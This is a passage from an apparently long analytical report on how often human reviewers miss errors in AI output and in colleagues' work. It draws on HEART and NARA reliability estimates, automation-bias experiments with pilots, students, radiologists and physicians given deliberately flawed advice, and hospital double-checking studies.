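The nurses would approve about 86 out of 200 wrong replies. The multipliers come from HEART, but the analyst chose the proportions, 0.5 and 0.3, and could defend quite different ones. The table below shows the result for other proportions and task types.

| Proportions for misjudged risk and poor feedback | Type C | Type D | Type M | Type E |
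|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Two analysts who agree on type D and on both conditions can still get different miss rates, one 0.15 and the other 1. If they also disagree about the task type, they can get almost any miss rate above 0.02. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors may calculate very different human error probabilities for the same task, and Chandler and colleagues rate HEART's reproducibility as low.

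A range around the 0.43 doesn't solve this problem. Bell and Holroyd apply the multipliers to the bounds as well as the nominal value, which gives a range of 0.29 to 0.62 for the nurses. That range reflects only the uncertainty in the type D value and treats the analyst's proportions as exact. A range that reflected both uncertainties would also include the results for other proportions the analyst considered plausible.

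Bell and Holroyd also warn against double counting. Type D already describes a task done rapidly, so an analyst who adds time shortage counts the hurry twice. At a proportion of 0.3, time shortage would multiply the nurses' miss rate by 4, taking it to the maximum of 1. HEART also has a separate condition for delayed or incomplete feedback (×4). Adding it at 0.3 would count the nurses' one feedback problem twice and raise their miss rate from 0.43 to 0.81.

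Multiplying the effects of bad conditions can also make the estimate too low. The Energy Institute points out that conditions such as inexperience and time pressure can reinforce each other, so that their combined effect is greater than the product of their separate effects. For example, nurses who never hear about their mistakes have no reason to revise their view of the risk. It is hard to say whether this effect or double counting would be larger in a given case.

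In *Application of HEART Technique for Human Reliability Assessment*, Stojiljkovic, Bijelic and Cvetkovic (2017) include the checking condition in their analysis of an accident during repairs to a power-line tower in Serbia. For one group of errors, they started from an error probability of 0.09 and applied four conditions. One was insufficient checking, which they set at a proportion of 0.3, giving a factor of 1.6. The result was 0.78, and without the checking condition it would have been 0.49. For another group, they started from 0.02 and finished at 0.87. The conditions therefore affected the results more than the task type did, and the analysts set the proportions knowing that an accident had happened.

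Their paper also shows why a safety case should quote a task's description and value along with its letter. It labels the 0.09 task G, but the standard list labels it D. A reader who looked up G in the standard list would find 0.0004, which is 225 times lower.

HEART has no rule for dependence, so it doesn't help much with a second reviewer. If two nurses work independently and each has a miss rate of 0.43, both miss a wrong reply 18% of the time. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, both miss it 31% of the time. Chandler and colleagues suggest that analysts could borrow THERP's treatment of dependence for NARA, HEART's nuclear successor, and an analyst could do the same with HEART.

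### What the later versions changed

In 2016, Williams and Julie Bell, who had also reviewed HEART with Holroyd, re-examined the evidence for the method. They assessed about 25,000 papers and other sources for data on the error-producing conditions and found 180 papers that met their standard. An experiment needed at least 10 participants per condition, participants representative of the working population, and usable counts of errors. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Williams's company paid for the work.

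Bell and Williams left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged and raised the multipliers of the other six. The multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings rose the most, from 1.2 to 3. High emotional stress went from 1.3 to 2, and a poor or hostile environment from 1.15 to 2. The increases for lost sleep, unnecessary extra team members and age were smaller. Bell and Williams also added two conditions: distraction, with a maximum multiplier of 4, and time of day, with a maximum of 2.4 for the worst hour, around 3 a.m., compared with the best, around 4 p.m.

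None of this changes the nurses' miss rate of 0.43, because the multipliers for misjudged risk and poor feedback stayed the same. The new conditions could raise it, though. If messages often interrupt the nurses and the analyst sets distraction at 0.2, the miss rate becomes 0.68.

The multiplier for the checking condition also stayed at 3, but not necessarily because new evidence supported it. Bell and Williams kept a multiplier if they found new evidence for it or if they found nothing to challenge it, and they don't state in their summary which applied to checking. They did not add a condition for reliance on automation. They thought the task types looked well supported but wanted more research on the distributions around the nominal values.

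NARA, the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment, is a version of HEART for nuclear plants that uses the same formula with new task types and multipliers. It comes closer than HEART to providing a value for checking. One of its task types, a "routine check of plant status", has a nominal value of 0.03. Checking equipment is quite different from judging an AI model's prose, although a person who checks a valve may well discover a colleague's mistake. Another type, interpreting a complex pattern of alarms, has a value of 0.2 and may be closer to a doctor's task of deciding whether an AI model's diagnosis makes sense.

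Chandler and colleagues list 18 error-producing conditions for NARA. None covers independent checking or reliance on automation, and HEART's condition for misjudged risk is also missing. Chandler and colleagues described the list as partial in 2006, but the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2015 review, *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques*, also counts 18, so the list was probably complete.

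NARA therefore gives the nurses a much lower miss rate. If the analyst treats their work as a routine check and keeps poor feedback at 0.3, the rate is 0.03 × 1.9, or 0.057, which is less than a seventh of the HEART result. Boredom has a multiplier of 3 in NARA, and including it at 0.5 would raise the miss rate to 0.11. An engineer outside the nuclear industry may have trouble justifying either figure, since NEA reports that NARA's documentation is largely proprietary and its scope is not clearly defined.

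Neither method covers automation bias, which may be partly because of how they model error. NEA describes first-generation methods, which include NARA, as treating failures as largely random events whose probability depends on features such as the layout of a control panel. Second-generation methods start from situations that mislead people into a particular mistake. A confident wrong answer from an AI model is such a situation, and it is awkward to represent by multiplying a base rate of random slips.

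### Comparison and absolute prediction

A common criticism of HEART is that it works better for comparing situations than for predicting how often people will fail. The Energy Institute takes a similar view of such methods in general, regarding the probability as only a best estimate. It worries that, over time, people will come to treat this estimate as a true measure of the risk. It still thinks analysts can learn which conditions matter most and so reduce errors.

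The arithmetic supports the criticism. The formula divides the nurses' miss rate by 2.5 if the clinic gives them an accurate picture of the risk, and by 1.9 if it gives them good feedback instead. These ratios are the same whether the analyst starts from type C, D or E, as long as the result stays below 1, so the hardest choice in HEART doesn't affect the comparison. The ratios still depend on the proportions, and telling nurses about their mistakes would probably also improve their sense of the risk.

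Williams defended the absolute values too, reporting that the predictions were fairly consistent and that assessors found them helpful "in both an absolute and relative sense". But assessors can find a prediction helpful even if it is inaccurate. Bell and Williams later wrote that any doubts about the conditions concern the size of their effects, not whether they matter or how they rank. That concedes much of the criticism, because a safety case needs the size. In early validation work that Williams reported in 1988, about 70% of HEART assessments fell within a factor of 10 of the measured value. For the nurses, a value 10 times lower than 0.43 would mean about 9 missed errors out of 200 instead of 86.

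## Reading miss rates from experiments with automated aids

In most of the experiments below that allow a miss rate to be calculated, people given wrong output by an automated aid accepted it, or overlooked what it left out, between 30% and 80% of the time. These rates come from counting what people did, so unlike HEART's estimate for the nurses, they don't depend on an analyst's choice of proportions. They can still vary with what the researchers counted. One paper may report 7% and another 65% for much the same behavior, because the first divides by every case in the experiment and the second only by the cases in which the aid was wrong.

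Many papers report rates whose denominator is not the number of wrong outputs, but some include enough detail for a reader to calculate the miss rate or at least put bounds on it.

### Students with an aid that sometimes failed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges for events that required them to press a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Each student faced 100 of these events. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid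 could be wrong and said that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and the students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions (65%). The 41% for omission errors and the 65% for commission errors can be read directly as miss rates, because the denominator is the number of times the aid failed.

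Skitka's total scores show that aided students missed 41% of the six unannounced events, not the 35% implied by the discussion, which gives their accuracy as 65%. Aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses on all 100 events and 83.03 on the 88 that the aid handled properly, which leaves 5.64 for the other 12. That is exactly the sum of 3.56 unannounced events noticed, which is a 41% miss rate, and 2.08 wrong instructions resisted. The 65% is probably the commission rate, used by mistake.

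A chart in the same report shows how many wrong instructions each student followed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 75% for the commission rate. The interval for omissions, about 30% to 52%, is rougher because Skitka gives one measure of variation for both groups combined. Nearly all of that variation must come from the students with the aid, because those without it missed so few events.

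The students also differed a lot. Nine of the 39 in the chart followed all six wrong instructions. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each one, only about three would have done so. Ten students followed two or fewer. The 65% from this experiment is a group average, and the reviewer on a one-reviewer team could be much better or much worse.

The 3% miss rate for unaided students is based on lenient scoring. A student missed one of the six events only by pressing nothing, and pressing the wrong button counted as noticing it. On the 88 ordinary events, where only correct responses counted, unaided students failed 18% of the time and aided students 6%. Over all 100 events, aided students did better, with 89 correct responses to 84. The claim in the 1999 paper's abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it is true of the events on which the aid failed,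 but not of the whole set. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when the aid is wrong, but poor evidence for taking the aid away.

On average, the aided students believed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt more strongly that it let them offload responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. A reviewer can believe that AI models make many mistakes and still leave the checking to the model.

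In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. They missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either rate. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10%, so the pairs behaved more like one reviewer than two, although the second person also had multiplication problems to solve. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction didn't help either. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

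Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, had pilots of computerized aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but the researchers found this in a later analysis, and careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with. Pilots were also likely to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so asking reviewers afterwards what they checked may be an unreliable way for a company to measure review.

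### What the published percentages count

Suppose that people in an experiment judge 1,000 cases alone, then see an AI model's advice and judge them again. (These figures are invented.) The advice is wrong in 250 cases. In 200 of those, people were right on their own, and they change 80 of these answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. In the other 50, they were wrong at the start and stay wrong. A paper could report any of these figures:

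| What the paper counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers changed to wrong, out of all cases | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Right answers changed to wrong, out of cases with wrong advice | 80 / 250 | 32% |
| Right answers changed to wrong, out of cases with wrong advice that people first got right | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Wrong final answers, out of cases with wrong advice | 130 / 250 | 52% |

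The miss rate is between 32% and 52%, depending on how many of the 50 cases in which people were wrong all along count as misses. Such a case is a miss if the person's answer matched the model's wrong answer, because they accepted the wrong output. If their wrong answer was different, they rejected the output for a bad reason, but in a real review they would at least have sent it back.

If a paper gives only the 8%, the conversion is:

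$$\text{rate per wrong output} = \frac{\text{share of all cases changed from right to wrong}}{\text{share of cases with wrong advice}} = \frac{0.08}{0.25} = 0.32$$

This assumes that people change right answers to wrong ones only when the advice is wrong. It also leaves out everyone who was wrong at the start, so the result is usually a lower limit on the rate of wrong final answers.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from an image-recognition model. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because laboratories need about that share of tumor cells for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of 25%,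 where the model's prediction also fell. Rosbach and colleagues report this 7% as the rate of automation bias.

To convert the 7% into a miss rate, we need to know how often the model's estimate was on the wrong side of 25%. Its cell detection was highly accurate on about half the images and had substantial errors on the rest, but an error in counting cells doesn't always move the estimate across 25%.

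| Images for which the model was on the wrong side of 25% | Wrong outputs, across 28 experts | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 280 | 14% |
| 5 of 20 | 140 | 27% |
| 3 of 20 | 84 | 45% |

So 7% of all cases is at least about 14% of wrong outputs, and could easily be three times that. The same applies to Stein's range of 6% to 11% for such switches by clinicians, which also has all cases as its denominator. But the model didn't necessarily cause all 38 changes, because two estimates of the same image, made two weeks apart, will sometimes fall on different sides of 25% even without advice.

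Rosbach and colleagues also gave the experts a ten-second countdown on half the images. The experts changed right answers to wrong ones just as often under time pressure, 19 times in 280, but those changes took them further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19. A count of misses would not show this difference.

The same denominator problem affects the low rates in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US military academy with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. The counts were 20 and 143, which implies totals of about 510 and 1,590 cases. These percentages are miss rates only if the advice was wrong in every case. If it was wrong in a quarter of cases, the miss rates would be 16% and 36%.

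Some papers report how many people erred at least once. In Skitka's experiment, 38 of the 39 students (97%) followed at least one wrong instruction, although the rate per wrong instruction was 65%. The share of people who err at least once grows with the number of chances they get, so it is useless for a safety case unless the number of chances is also known.

Other papers report ratios, which give a miss rate only if we also know how often people err unaided. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong decision 26% more likely. That would raise an unaided error rate of 10% to about 13%, and one of 43% to about 54%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided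 level. A probability above 10% can't increase tenfold, so the factor of ten probably refers to odds.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Radiologists had the highest error rates. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong rating 80% of the time, moderately experienced ones 75%, and very experienced ones 55%.

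These percentages have the right denominator, but they include any wrong rating, even one that differed from the suggestion, so they are upper limits on the miss rate. When the suggestion was right, radiologists gave the wrong rating 18% to 20% of the time, and some of them would surely have done worse with no suggestion. The gap between 80% and 20% therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.

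A 2025 trial is closer to the present question because the advice came from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

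In the main result, the group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on a marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning, and the control group scored 84.9%. The scheme gives credit for evidence and next steps as well as for the diagnosis, so the lost points don't correspond to a number of accepted errors. A more useful measure is how often the physician's top diagnosis was right, which was 76.1% of cases with flawed recommendations and 90.5% in the control group. The error rates were therefore 23.9% and 9.5%.

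The 23.9% covers all six cases, and only three had flawed recommendations. If physicians did as well as the control group on the other three, with an error rate of 9.5%, the rate on the flawed cases must have been:

$$2 \times 23.9\% - 9.5\% = 38.3\%$$

The 95% interval is about 23% to 54% if we treat the cases as independent, and somewhat wider if we account for each physician diagnosing several. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the groups was 18.3 percentage points instead of 14.4, which would raise the estimate from 38% to 46%. The calculation also assumes that the three flawed cases were no harder than the others. Whatever their difficulty, the rate can't have been above 48%, the rate if the physicians had made all their errors on the flawed cases.

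Physicians in this trial were free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. The others never opened its recommendations, so they can't have been misled by them. If they erred at the control group's rate, those who consulted ChatGPT were wrong on about 51% of the flawed cases. That is arguably the better figure for a reviewer, whose job is to look at every output.

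The control group had correct advice, so its 9.5% is not an unaided error rate. Unaided physicians would probably have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, but it also cites newer work suggesting larger benefits for physicians with AI training. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had AI training.

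In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the recommendation's accuracy as judged by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on those cases.

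The outcome is again a score for reasoning, not a miss rate. The result still suggests that physicians accept fewer errors when something independent of the model warns them about a particular case. But a safety case that relies on the traffic light should count it as a separate safeguard with its own error rate, because the three models will sometimes show green for a wrong recommendation.

In both trials, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so they knew exactly which outputs were wrong. But the errors a newer model makes on its own may be easier or harder to spot. Fluent explanations might also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* similarly criticizes earlier research for mostly assessing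 whether the models' diagnoses were right and neglecting how their explanations influence physicians.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Two experiments from 2026 used AI-written code. Neither gives a miss rate, although an engineer with a code-review process would look for one in papers like these.

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in a beginners' programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the researchers' software had the same model produce five versions with a realistic bug, and showed the student the first one that still ran but failed a test. The students could run this code and see which test had failed, so they didn't have to decide whether it was wrong. The experiment therefore measured how well they repaired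 errors, not how often they missed them.

When the bug was planted, students edited the code directly more often, and their next attempt succeeded more often, than when the failure came from their own prompt. But they had seen the test results, and a failing test makes an error much easier to catch than reading the code alone. Researchers could measure a miss rate with the same software by hiding the test results and asking students to approve or reject each program before running it.

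In the other experiment, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, each with two possible fixes. GPT-4o had written one fix and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, and both passed the relevant tests. Participants had to choose one fix and could not reject both. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the fixes and an AI model the other, and let them choose again.

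Some participants switched to the fix they now believed a human had written, although most ignored the information. Those who switched showed a bias against AI output, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. They would not necessarily catch more errors, because someone can prefer human code and still read a model's code carelessly. A reviewer who rejects AI code on principle will also reject good code.

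The effort needed to reject an output may affect miss rates more than reviewers' attitudes toward AI do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. Many review screens also make errors harder to correct, for example by requiring a written explanation for a rejection but only one click for an approval.

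Experiments with online workers may exaggerate the problem, because the workers have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the other nine also did so, and they found much weaker bias than the remaining six. This is a reason to give more weight to the results from physicians and radiologists than to those from students, though the rates in both medical experiments were still high.

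### Errors people would make anyway

The gap between aided and unaided error rates varies widely across experiments. The rigged electrocardiogram system that Stein describes raised the residents' error rate by 9 percentage points, from 43% to 52%. Skitka's aid raised the students' omission rate by 38 points, from 3% to 41%. A reader who saw only the aided rates would think that the electrocardiogram system had done more harm.

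It also helps to ask what share of the right answers the wrong advice destroyed. If people are wrong at a rate $u$ on their own and $m$ with wrong advice, and the wrong advice never leads anyone to a right answer by accident, the share is:

$$\frac{m - u}{1 - u}$$

For the electrocardiograms, this is 0.09 / 0.57, or 16%. For the unannounced events, it is 0.38 / 0.97, or 39%.

A safety case needs the full miss rate, not just the part that the aid caused. If a reviewer approves a wrong dose, the harm to the patient is the same whether the reviewer trusted the AI model or would have made the same mistake alone. Subtracting the unaided rate would understate how often reviewers miss errors.

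The unaided rate is useful for deciding what to change. Suppose a hospital asks physicians to write down their own reading before they see the model's, so that the advice can't influence it. For the electrocardiograms, even removing all of the model's influence would lower the miss rate by only those 9 percentage points, and the hospital would do better to look for physicians who read electrocardiograms well. For a task like the one in the flight simulator, removing the aid's influence could eliminate nearly all the misses.

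Skitka's experiments have no unaided rate for commission errors, because the students without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow. Their results show only that people can usually notice the events in these experiments when they look for themselves.

### The miss rates in one table

The table gives the rates per wrong output. The medical rows for radiologists and ChatGPT-4o include every wrong final answer, even those that differed from the advice, so the true miss rates may be lower. The rate for pathologists is a minimum because it includes only right answers that changed to wrong ones and is based on the assumption that the model was on the wrong side of 25% for half the images. A dash means there is no unaided rate or interval to report.

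| Study | Task | Error type | Miss rate | Unaided error rate | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, 80 students | Flight simulator | Omission | 41% | 3% | 30% to 52% |
| Skitka, 80 students | Flight simulator | Commission | 65% | — | 56% to 75% |
| Skitka, 144 students | Flight simulator, alone or in pairs | Omission | 31% | — | 25% to 37% |
| Skitka, 144 students | Flight simulator, alone or in pairs | Commission | 54% | — | 48% to 61% |
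| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | Rating mammograms | Commission | 55% to 80%, depending on experience | — (18% to 20% with correct advice) | — |
| ChatGPT-4o trial, 44 physicians | Diagnosing written cases | Commission | 38% | — (10% with correct advice) | 23% to 54% |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts | Estimating tumor cells | Commission | At least 14% | — | — |

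## How often people miss errors made by other people

People miss many errors even when no machine is involved. Most of the measurements come from hospitals, where one nurse often checks a drug that another has prepared. In the studies below, staff missed between 0% and about 90% of errors, depending largely on the type of error. THERP assigns a 0.1 probability of missing an error in a routine check with written materials, so some of the gap between the handbook and the experiments with automated aids would probably remain even without automation bias.

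### Errors planted in simulations

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking, in which two people verify the same details before a patient receives a drug. They rated only three as good. In one of these, a 2018 trial, Douglass and colleagues had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong drug and a wrong dose. About half the pairs gave insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check. The others gave midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check.

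| Planted error | Missed with a single check | Missed with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 91% | 67% |
| Wrong drug | 46% | 0% |

Each group had only about 20 pairs, so these rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 67% is about 45% to 83%, and the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as 16%. Nurses may also take more care with insulin than with midazolam whatever the policy, which would make the second nurse look more useful than they were.

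THERP gives a second checker a miss rate of 0.5. Averaged over the two errors, wrong drug and wrong dose, nurses missed 68% with a single check and 33% with a double check, so the second nurse let through about half of what one nurse would have missed. This match with THERP is partly luck, because the second nurse stopped all the wrong drugs but only about a quarter of the wrong doses that a single nurse would have missed. The single-check rates fit THERP less well. Its upper bound for a routine check with written materials is 0.5, but nurses checking alone missed 91% of the wrong doses.

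The doses may have been so much harder to check because they required arithmetic. Koyama and colleagues report that observers at a British children's hospital watched nurses give 2,000 doses. The nurses followed the double-checking procedure at least 90% of the time for 11 of its 15 steps, but only 30% of the time for the dose calculation. If THERP's 0.1 is right for nurses who recalculate the dose, and the 70% who don't miss every error, the overall miss rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.73. In that case the table would be sound, but it would not apply to a check that people mostly skip. The trial only partly supports this explanation, because every pair assigned to double-check did so, though some may have checked without recalculating the dose.

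People also miss errors that take no arithmetic to find. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians prepared and gave an opioid. Of these participants, 45% missed a documented allergy, 45% missed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, 40% missed that the names on the patient's wristband and in the electronic record differed, and 37% missed that the drug had expired. A person can catch most of these errors by comparing two pieces of text. The rates are about four times THERP's nominal value but within its upper bound.

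The median participant in that simulation also completed only one of the seven items in the double check. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. An engineer who credits "a double check by a second clinician" in a safety case would be relying on steps that these clinicians mostly skipped.

Miss rates are harder to measure on real wards, because somebody has to know about the errors that checkers caught as well as those that reached patients. Koyama and colleagues cite one study, in 12 rural American hospitals, that counted both. Nine of 10 errors (90%) reached the patient when two people checked, 16 of 23 (70%) when one person checked, and 4 of 12 (33%) when staff scanned bar codes. These numbers are tiny, and Koyama and colleagues rated the study as poor. Some of the errors may also have happened after the last check, when no checker could have stopped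 them.

### What a second person adds on the ward

Most ward studies count only the errors that reach patients, with and without a second check. They still give a rough miss rate for the second checker:

$$\text{implied miss rate} = \frac{\text{error rate with a second check}}{\text{error rate without one}}$$

The formula assumes that the first nurse works equally well whether or not a colleague will check later. If the first nurse is less careful when expecting a check, the ratio measures the net benefit of adding the second person, which is arguably the right benefit to claim in a safety case.

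The largest direct-observation study of this kind took place at an Australian children's hospital. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. For those, double-checking made no significant difference to the odds of an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

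The table compares this result with others from the review by Koyama and colleagues. All the studies except the 1992 trial report odds ratios, which the table shows as if they were ratios of error rates. When errors are common, the true ratio of rates is closer to 100% than the figure shown. A figure above 100% means more errors with the second check than without it.

| Study | Implied miss rate of the second check | 95% interval |
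|---|---|---|
| Westbrook and colleagues, mandatory checks | 89% | 65% to 121% |
| Westbrook and colleagues, optional checks | 71% | 54% to 95% |
| Australian geriatric wards, 1992 trial | 71% | 54% to 93% |
| American hospital, insulin, 2016 trial | 85% | 59% to 121% |
| Finnish hospital, 2015 observation | 44% | 27% to 72% |

Only the Finnish result is as good as THERP's 0.5 for a second checker. The others suggest that 0.5 is somewhat optimistic, but each has problems. Studies typically report errors in 20% to 25% of doses, but the 1992 trial recorded them in fewer than 0.3%, so its records probably left out most errors. In the insulin trial, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the charts for errors by nurses who worked alone. This difference favored double-checking.

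The children's hospital study has a different weakness, which is its small comparison group. Nurses skipped or didn't complete a required double check for only 231 doses, compared with 3,332 that were fully checked. The 231 may have been simpler doses, and even an incomplete check can catch some errors. All the ward studies also count some errors that a second checker could hardly prevent, such as injecting a drug too fast after the check, and these push the ratio toward 100%.

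Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose (odds ratio 0.71). Policy left the choice to them for 1,577 doses, and they double-checked about a quarter of these. Nurses may ask for a check when something looks odd, which would resemble the alerting factors that halve the miss rate in THERP. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway, in which case checking explains less of the difference.

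Each double check in a hospital took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies were lacking, but argued that hospitals should still use independent double checks judiciously. That is reasonable for a hospital, where even a weak check may prevent a death. But a safety case must estimate how often the check misses errors, and weak evidence can't support a low estimate.

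The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions gives a lower "average" error rate in checking, about 5%, which is half of THERP's 0.1. It is hard to know when this average applies, because the same pairs of nurses missed none of the wrong drugs but two thirds of the wrong doses.

### Independent and primed checks

A check is independent if the second person works out the answer without knowing what the first person concluded, and primed if the second person learns that conclusion before giving a verdict. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a blog post from the consultancy Human Reliability, gives the example of a nurse who asks a colleague, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The colleague then expects to see morphine. If the nurse instead held out the syringe and asked what it contained, the colleague would have to read the label.

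On the Australian wards, policy required a double check for 3,563 doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of these a primed check and 1.0% an independent one. A hospital manager who looked only at compliance would see a high rate. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a documented check isn't necessarily independent. Similarly, clicking an approval button in software isn't necessarily an independent check.

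This finding shows that primed checks achieved little. Independent checks might plausibly have achieved more, but Westbrook and colleagues observed only 36 of them, far too few for a useful comparison. The finding is therefore not proof that independent checks work better, though it is often taken as such.

There are good reasons to expect a difference. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) describe tasks in which information from the first person gives the second a false expectation, so the second misses the error. At a British nuclear site their firm helped review, checks had become habitual, with little real appraisal of the work. Staff relied on someone else to spot mistakes and were reluctant to object when checking a senior colleague's work. The nuclear industry distinguishes a peer check, in which two people work together at the same time and place, from independent verification,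 in which the second person checks the work later and separately.

Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, adds that checkers are biased toward answering "yes". Most items on a checklist are correct, so a person who ticks "yes" hundreds of times comes to expect it. Nakata suggests asking for something the checker can't guess, such as "How much lux does the light emit?" instead of "Is the light on?" For the contract summary with the wrong notice period, a company could ask the reviewer to write down the number of days in the contract and the clause that gives it, instead of asking whether the summary is accurate.

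The best measurements of priming come from the experiments with automated aids, because they compare performance on the same task with and without the aid's answer. Priming did a lot of harm in the flight simulator, where people did well alone, but little harm in reading electrocardiograms, where people did not do well alone.

Separate work doesn't make errors fully independent either. In double data entry, two people type the same records separately and software flags every difference. Nakata cites a finding that 10% to 15% of typing errors survive this check, presumably because some handwriting or layouts mislead both typists in the same way. That rate is close to THERP's minimum of one in seven under moderate dependence.

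A second reviewer in the same room may not catch any more errors. Human Reliability summarizes a 2023 review in which McMullan and colleagues found nine studies of two-person checks outside healthcare, and no evidence that two people detected more errors than one. In three studies of simulated chemical plants, pairs cross-checked the automation less than individuals did and noticed fewer of its failures. Four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search had mixed results. Pairs sometimes found more surface errors, such as misspellings, but individuals found more of the errors that depended on context. Most of the participants were students, and the samples were small, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit. The proofreading results are a little worrying for AI review, because a fluent model leaves few surface errors and the reviewer mostly needs to find errors that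 depend on context.

A reviewer who sees an AI model's diagnosis, figure or finished code before working out their own answer is doing a primed check, and the model's answer often comes with an explanation of why it is right. THERP's 0.1 already allows for some trust in a colleague, but the checks it covers, such as confirming a valve's position, don't come with a written argument that the work is correct. To make the check independent, the reviewer would have to reach an answer before opening the model's, which would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

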